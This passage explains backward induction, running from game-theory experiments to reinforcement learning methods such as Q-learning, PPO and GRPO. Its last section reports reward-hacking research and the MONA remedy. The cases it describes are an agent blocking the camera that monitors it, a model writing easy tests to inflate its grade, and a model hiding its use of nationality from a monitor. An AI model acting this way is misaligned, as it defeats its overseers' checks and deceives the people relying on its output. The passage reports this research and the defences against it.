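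If both players care only about money, the game can be solved backward from the last round, where the proposer can keep practically all of the $1.25. The other player must therefore offer $1.25 in the second round, and keeps $1.25. Knowing this, the proposer can offer $1.25 in the first round and keep $3.75. The average offer in the experiment, however, was $2.11.

That could be due to fairness, or to fear that the other player would reject a low offer out of spite. To find out, the researchers hid the three sums on a computer screen and recorded which ones the players looked at. Anyone working backward would start with the last sum. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, reports that about 10% never looked at it. The less a player's search resembled backward induction, the further their decisions were from the predicted ones.

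In another version, people played against a computer that they knew would play perfectly and had no feelings to consider. According to Johnson and colleagues' working paper (1998), the average offer fell only from $2.11 to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, it fell to $1.22. Replacing the human opponent therefore lowered the offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62. The working paper attributes most of the departure from backward induction to limited computation, while Crawford attributes roughly half to it, but in either case most people could work backward once taught.

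People seem to fail at backward induction even when the stakes are high. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants in turn spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed a dollar wins. Many contestants decided whether to spin again as if they had to beat only the next person.

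### The centipede game

The best-known test of backward induction is the *centipede game*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In the version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), two players take turns choosing either to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles both piles.

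| Move | Who decides | If they take, Ann gets | If they take, Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Ben | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | Ann | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Ben | $0.80 | $3.20 |

If both always pass, Ann gets $6.40 and Ben $1.60. At move 4, Ben does better by taking $3.20 than by passing and getting $1.60. Ann foresees this, so at move 3 she takes $1.60 rather than pass and be left with $0.80. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so Ann should take the $0.40 at once, although both would be much better off if they kept passing. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, which also included a longer version and one with higher stakes, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move.

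Studies of chess players, who ought to be good at this, conflict. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found in *Field Centipedes* (2009) that 69% of the chess players they tested stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff found in *Checkmate* (2011) that world-class chess players almost never stopped immediately and behaved much like students.

Levitt and colleagues also had their players try Race to 100. In one version, two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who leaves the total at 89 can always win, because the opponent must then leave it between 90 and 99. The same is true of 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can win by choosing 1. Many of the chess players worked this out. How well players did was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game, which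 suggests that those who passed were not simply unable to reason backward.

In Race to 100, the right move wins whatever the opponent does, but in the centipede game, Ann should take the 40 cents only if she expects Ben to take at his first turn. Suppose she thinks he will pass with probability q, and plans to take at move 3 if he does. Passing is then worth 1.60q + 0.20(1 − q), which is more than 0.40 if q is above 1/7. Against the students in most experiments, passing had the higher expected payoff.

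Palacios-Huerta and Volij found signs that people think this way. Only 3% of games between students ended at the first move, but when the students moved first against chess players, 30% did. Different expectations might also explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently, though neither study settles this.

Another difficulty with the textbook solution is that backward induction in general needs strong and disputed assumptions about what players know of one another, as Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016) note in *King of the Hill*. If Ann passes at move 1, she has done something the theory rules out. Ben then has reason to doubt that she will take at move 3, and if he thinks she may well pass again, he should pass too.

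Ann can still work backward. She can treat Ben's replies as chance events, with probabilities based on how people like him usually play, and solve her own side of the game from the end. The answer will change with the opponent. When Johnson and colleagues had people trained in backward induction bargain with untrained ones, the offers ended up about halfway between the theoretical $1.25 and the usual $2.11.

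## How does reinforcement learning use the principle to train AI agents?

The owner of the gold mines knew how likely the machine was to break, and a chess program is given the rules for moving each piece. In reinforcement learning, the program that chooses the actions, called the *agent*, usually starts without such information. It has to estimate values by trying actions and recording what follows.

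### Values from experience

Suppose an agent always passes through three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves C. With γ = 0.9, backward induction gives C a value of 1, B a value of 0.9 and A a value of 0.81. *Temporal-difference learning* arrives at the same values by going through the states forward, many times. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate for s:

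V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes a step of real experience. The learning rate α determines how much of the gap the agent closes. With α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the values develop like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one run | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two runs | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After three runs | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
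| After very many runs | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first run, the agent learns nothing about A and B, because its estimate for C is still 0 when it passes through them. The reward then affects one more state with each run. If the agent updated C first, then B, then A, with a learning rate of 1, one run would be enough, and the method would be backward induction. A lower learning rate is useful when results depend partly on chance, because one run may be lucky and the agent needs an average over many.

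Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn from each step before the run ends and combine experience from different runs. If the agent later reaches B from a new state D, it can estimate D's value using its estimate for B, which draws on earlier runs.

### The best action or the usual one

In the chain, the agent had no choices to make. An agent that has choices can learn how much a state is worth if it acts as well as possible from there, or how much the state is worth if it keeps acting as it usually does. Both calculations are recursive, and people often confuse them.

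*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, aims at the first. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and updates it by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum applies the principle of optimality. The agent values its present action as if it will choose the best action next, even if it then explores by doing something else. It can therefore learn good behaviour from records of mediocre behaviour. If it keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state and tries them all often enough, the estimates converge to the optimal values.

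The curse of dimensionality makes such a table impossible for most interesting problems. DQN, a program that Google DeepMind described in 2015, replaced the table with a neural network and learned to play Atari video games from screen images. A network can estimate values for states it was not trained on, but the guarantee of convergence no longer holds.

Q-learning can go wrong when the maximum in its update assumes choices that no policy available to the agent could make together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, give an example with four states in a row and a reward of 2 at the end. The agent can instead take a reward of 0.3 at the start, with a 10% chance of jumping to the last state. Their simple approximator can't represent a policy that moves on from both the second and the third state, so the agent can't walk the whole row. The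 best available policy takes the 0.3 and collects the 2 if the jump happens, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning settles on a policy worth only 0.3. The exchange argument behind the principle fails here because it requires the better remainder to be available.

Some of the best-known successes did not use temporal-difference learning. AlphaZero, for example, learned its value estimates from the final results of games it played against itself. In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park observes that most of reinforcement learning's large real-world successes came from methods that train on fresh attempts by the current policy. Variants of two such methods, PPO and GRPO, were dominant for language models.

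PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. The expectation comes from a *critic*, a learned model that estimates the value of a state during training. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or part of a word, and the only reward often comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer.

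The critic estimates the value of a state under the current policy, so its recursion has an average where Q-learning has a maximum:

V(s) = average over the policy's own actions of [r + γV(s′)].

Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1, another leads to 0, and the policy picks each half the time. Q-learning would value the state at 1, but the critic should value it at the average, 0.5. The successful action then gets a credit of +0.5 and the other gets −0.5. PPO usually also counts the gaps between estimates at later steps, giving less weight to later gaps, because a single gap is misleading when the critic is wrong.

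PPO uses the principle of optimality indirectly, by repeatedly improving a policy. It starts from an existing policy, as Bellman recommended, but improves it in small steps. If no change of action can improve the policy in any state, the average value of the policy's actions equals the highest value of any action, and the critic's equation becomes the Bellman equation. Training with neural networks is not guaranteed to reach that point.

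### Credit for each step

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the credit for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every step of the successful ones gets a credit of about +1.73, and every step of the failed ones gets about −0.58, including any correct steps that came before the mistake.

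This crude method became popular because accurate critics take a lot of computing power and are hard to train. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary critics could predict one fixed model's chances of solving maths problems. Critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and at every size the error varied sharply from one training run to another. The researchers argue that some value functions need more steps of computation than an ordinary critic can perform in its single pass through the network. Their theory doesn't show that this is true of maths problems, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

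Their alternative is a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model being assessed and that model's recent success rate. This helps because a value depends on the policy as well as the state. Even GPT-5 was poor at judging a partial solution without enough information about the model that would finish it. Models trained with the generative critic kept improving on maths problems after those trained with other methods had levelled off.

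When an agent acts over many turns, different attempts at a task often pass through the same states, which provides another way to estimate the values of those states. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges identical observations from eight attempts into a graph. It then sets each state's value to the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taken over all the steps observed from that state, and repeats this until the values settle. This is Bellman's repeated substitution with an average instead of a maximum. The method uses the resulting credit only at states from which the attempts continued in at least two different ways, because other states have no alternatives to compare.

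On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, averaging gave a success rate of 90.4%, while using the maximum instead gave 65.4%. Suppose eight attempts reach what looks like the same state, and one of them succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the average is 1/8 and the maximum is 1. But that one success may have been due to luck or to something the observation leaves out, such as what the agent was carrying. Eight attempts may not provide the complete state that the principle needs, or the reliable knowledge of what each action leads to that the maximum needs. A rival method that values states by the shortest observed path to success barely learned from the raw observations, but reached 92.7% once its state included details such as location and inventory.

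Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also average over observed behaviour, but solve for all the values at once. They credit each action with the difference between its value and the average for its state. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, their method scored 96.09% on ALFWorld, 5.59 points more than the best method they compared it with. They did not compare it with Gated-BEPO, which had reached 93.2% with the same model in separate experiments.

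Most of the improvement over uniform credit does not depend on the recursion. When every step in an attempt received the same credit, the success rate was 76.56%. Adding separate credit for each step, based on the average final outcome of all visits to a state, raised it to 92.97%. The full recursion added another three percentage points.

Merging states works only if attempts return to the same states, which is less likely in open-ended research than in a simulated kitchen. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a learned critic and corrects it where it seems least reliable. It restarts the agent from selected points in an attempt and combines the results with the critic's estimate. For example, if the critic predicts 0.5 and three new continuations all fail, the estimate drops to 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13.

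With a 9-billion-parameter model, FOCUS answered 55.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed collection of documents. GRPO scored 48.2% with the same budget for generating text. FOCUS beat GRPO by 2.3 points on one measure of finding the files that a software fix should change, and tied with it on another. The models trained in these four papers were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

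### Errors that add up

Bootstrapping also passes errors from one estimate to the next. If the agent overestimates the value of C by 0.1, its target for B will be 0.09 too high. The agent will then use its estimate for B, which has errors of its own, to update A. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, the error in a state's estimated value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end.

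Over 1,000 steps, one-step errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, and typically to about 0.3 if they are independent. Training measures only the one-step errors, so it can appear to succeed while the value estimates for early steps are badly wrong. Discounting limits this buildup, but with γ = 0.99 it also shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to less than a ten-thousandth of its size.

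*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up of errors with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. One version of DQN bootstrapped after every step. Another added up the rewards from 64 steps before it used an estimate, which cuts the longest chain from 4,096 links to 64. The two had similar one-step errors, but the one-step version's values were much less accurate, especially far from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

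More data didn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues collected up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, 1,000 times the usual amount. All four standard methods they tested still failed completely at the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes. Targets that covered several steps helped considerably, as did policies that first choose an intermediate goal. However, no method mastered every task.

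These agents learned from fixed records. As Park's post explains, PPO and similar methods suffer much less from the build-up because they collect fresh attempts and can follow them further before relying on an estimate, though this makes the results noisier. That works when attempts are quick and easy to collect, as with text or board games, but a robot needs months to collect as many.

Longer targets can make a good state look poor, because a 64-step target counts the consequences of every bad decision recorded in those 64 steps. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives, which means that, by the critic's estimate, the action could belong to the best remainder. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, their method's average success rate was 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the best method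 using fixed targets and 0.62 for another recent method. Since 77% of the targets still covered only one step, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right targets to extend.

A more radical remedy is to join whole stretches of a path. In the road trip from Lisbon to Warsaw, both halves of the fastest route must themselves be fastest routes. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use this for tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible. If the goal g is d steps away from s, the value is γᵈ, so the values of two stretches can be multiplied:

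V(s, g) = max over midpoints w of V(s, w) × V(w, g).

With γ = 0.9, a two-step stretch has a value of 0.81 and a three-step stretch has a value of 0.729. Multiplying these gives about 0.59, the value of all five steps. Each round can double the length of the known stretches, so 4,096 steps need 12 rounds in the best case. Taking the maximum over all possible midpoints would favour midpoints whose values the agent overestimates, so the method considers only points on the same recorded path.

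On one robot puzzle, Transitive RL succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 19% for one-step temporal-difference learning and 47% for learning directly from the recorded distances. A multi-step method did about as well when the researchers tuned its number of steps for each task, but Transitive RL doesn't need that tuning. It applies only to tasks about reaching goals, and it can misjudge values when chance affects the outcome.

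### When the reward is wrong

Accurate values don't help if the reward is flawed. Suppose the agent in the three-state chain earns its reward of 1 by exploiting a mistake in the grading. The value of A still rises to 0.81, and the agent learns to take the early steps that make the exploit possible. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want.

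*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a small grid world, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers calculated the values by repeating Bellman's substitution, and the number of repetitions determined how many steps ahead the agent planned. When it planned far enough ahead, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole.

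Their remedy, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the value of the next state from the calculation. In its place, an overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, and the agent maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for each step separately. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step. But later rewards don't affect the credit for earlier steps, so training no longer encourages the agent to prepare an exploit. In the grid world, it pushed in one box as intended.

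The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write tests for a programming problem and then write code, and they graded the code with those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better code, although the researchers gave both versions the same feedback.

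In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used the difference to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

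MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and training can still reward an agent for making a step look better to the overseer than it is. The approval must also not depend on what happens later. When the researchers based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned.

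MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits people could usually still detect and correct. They developed MONA for more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.
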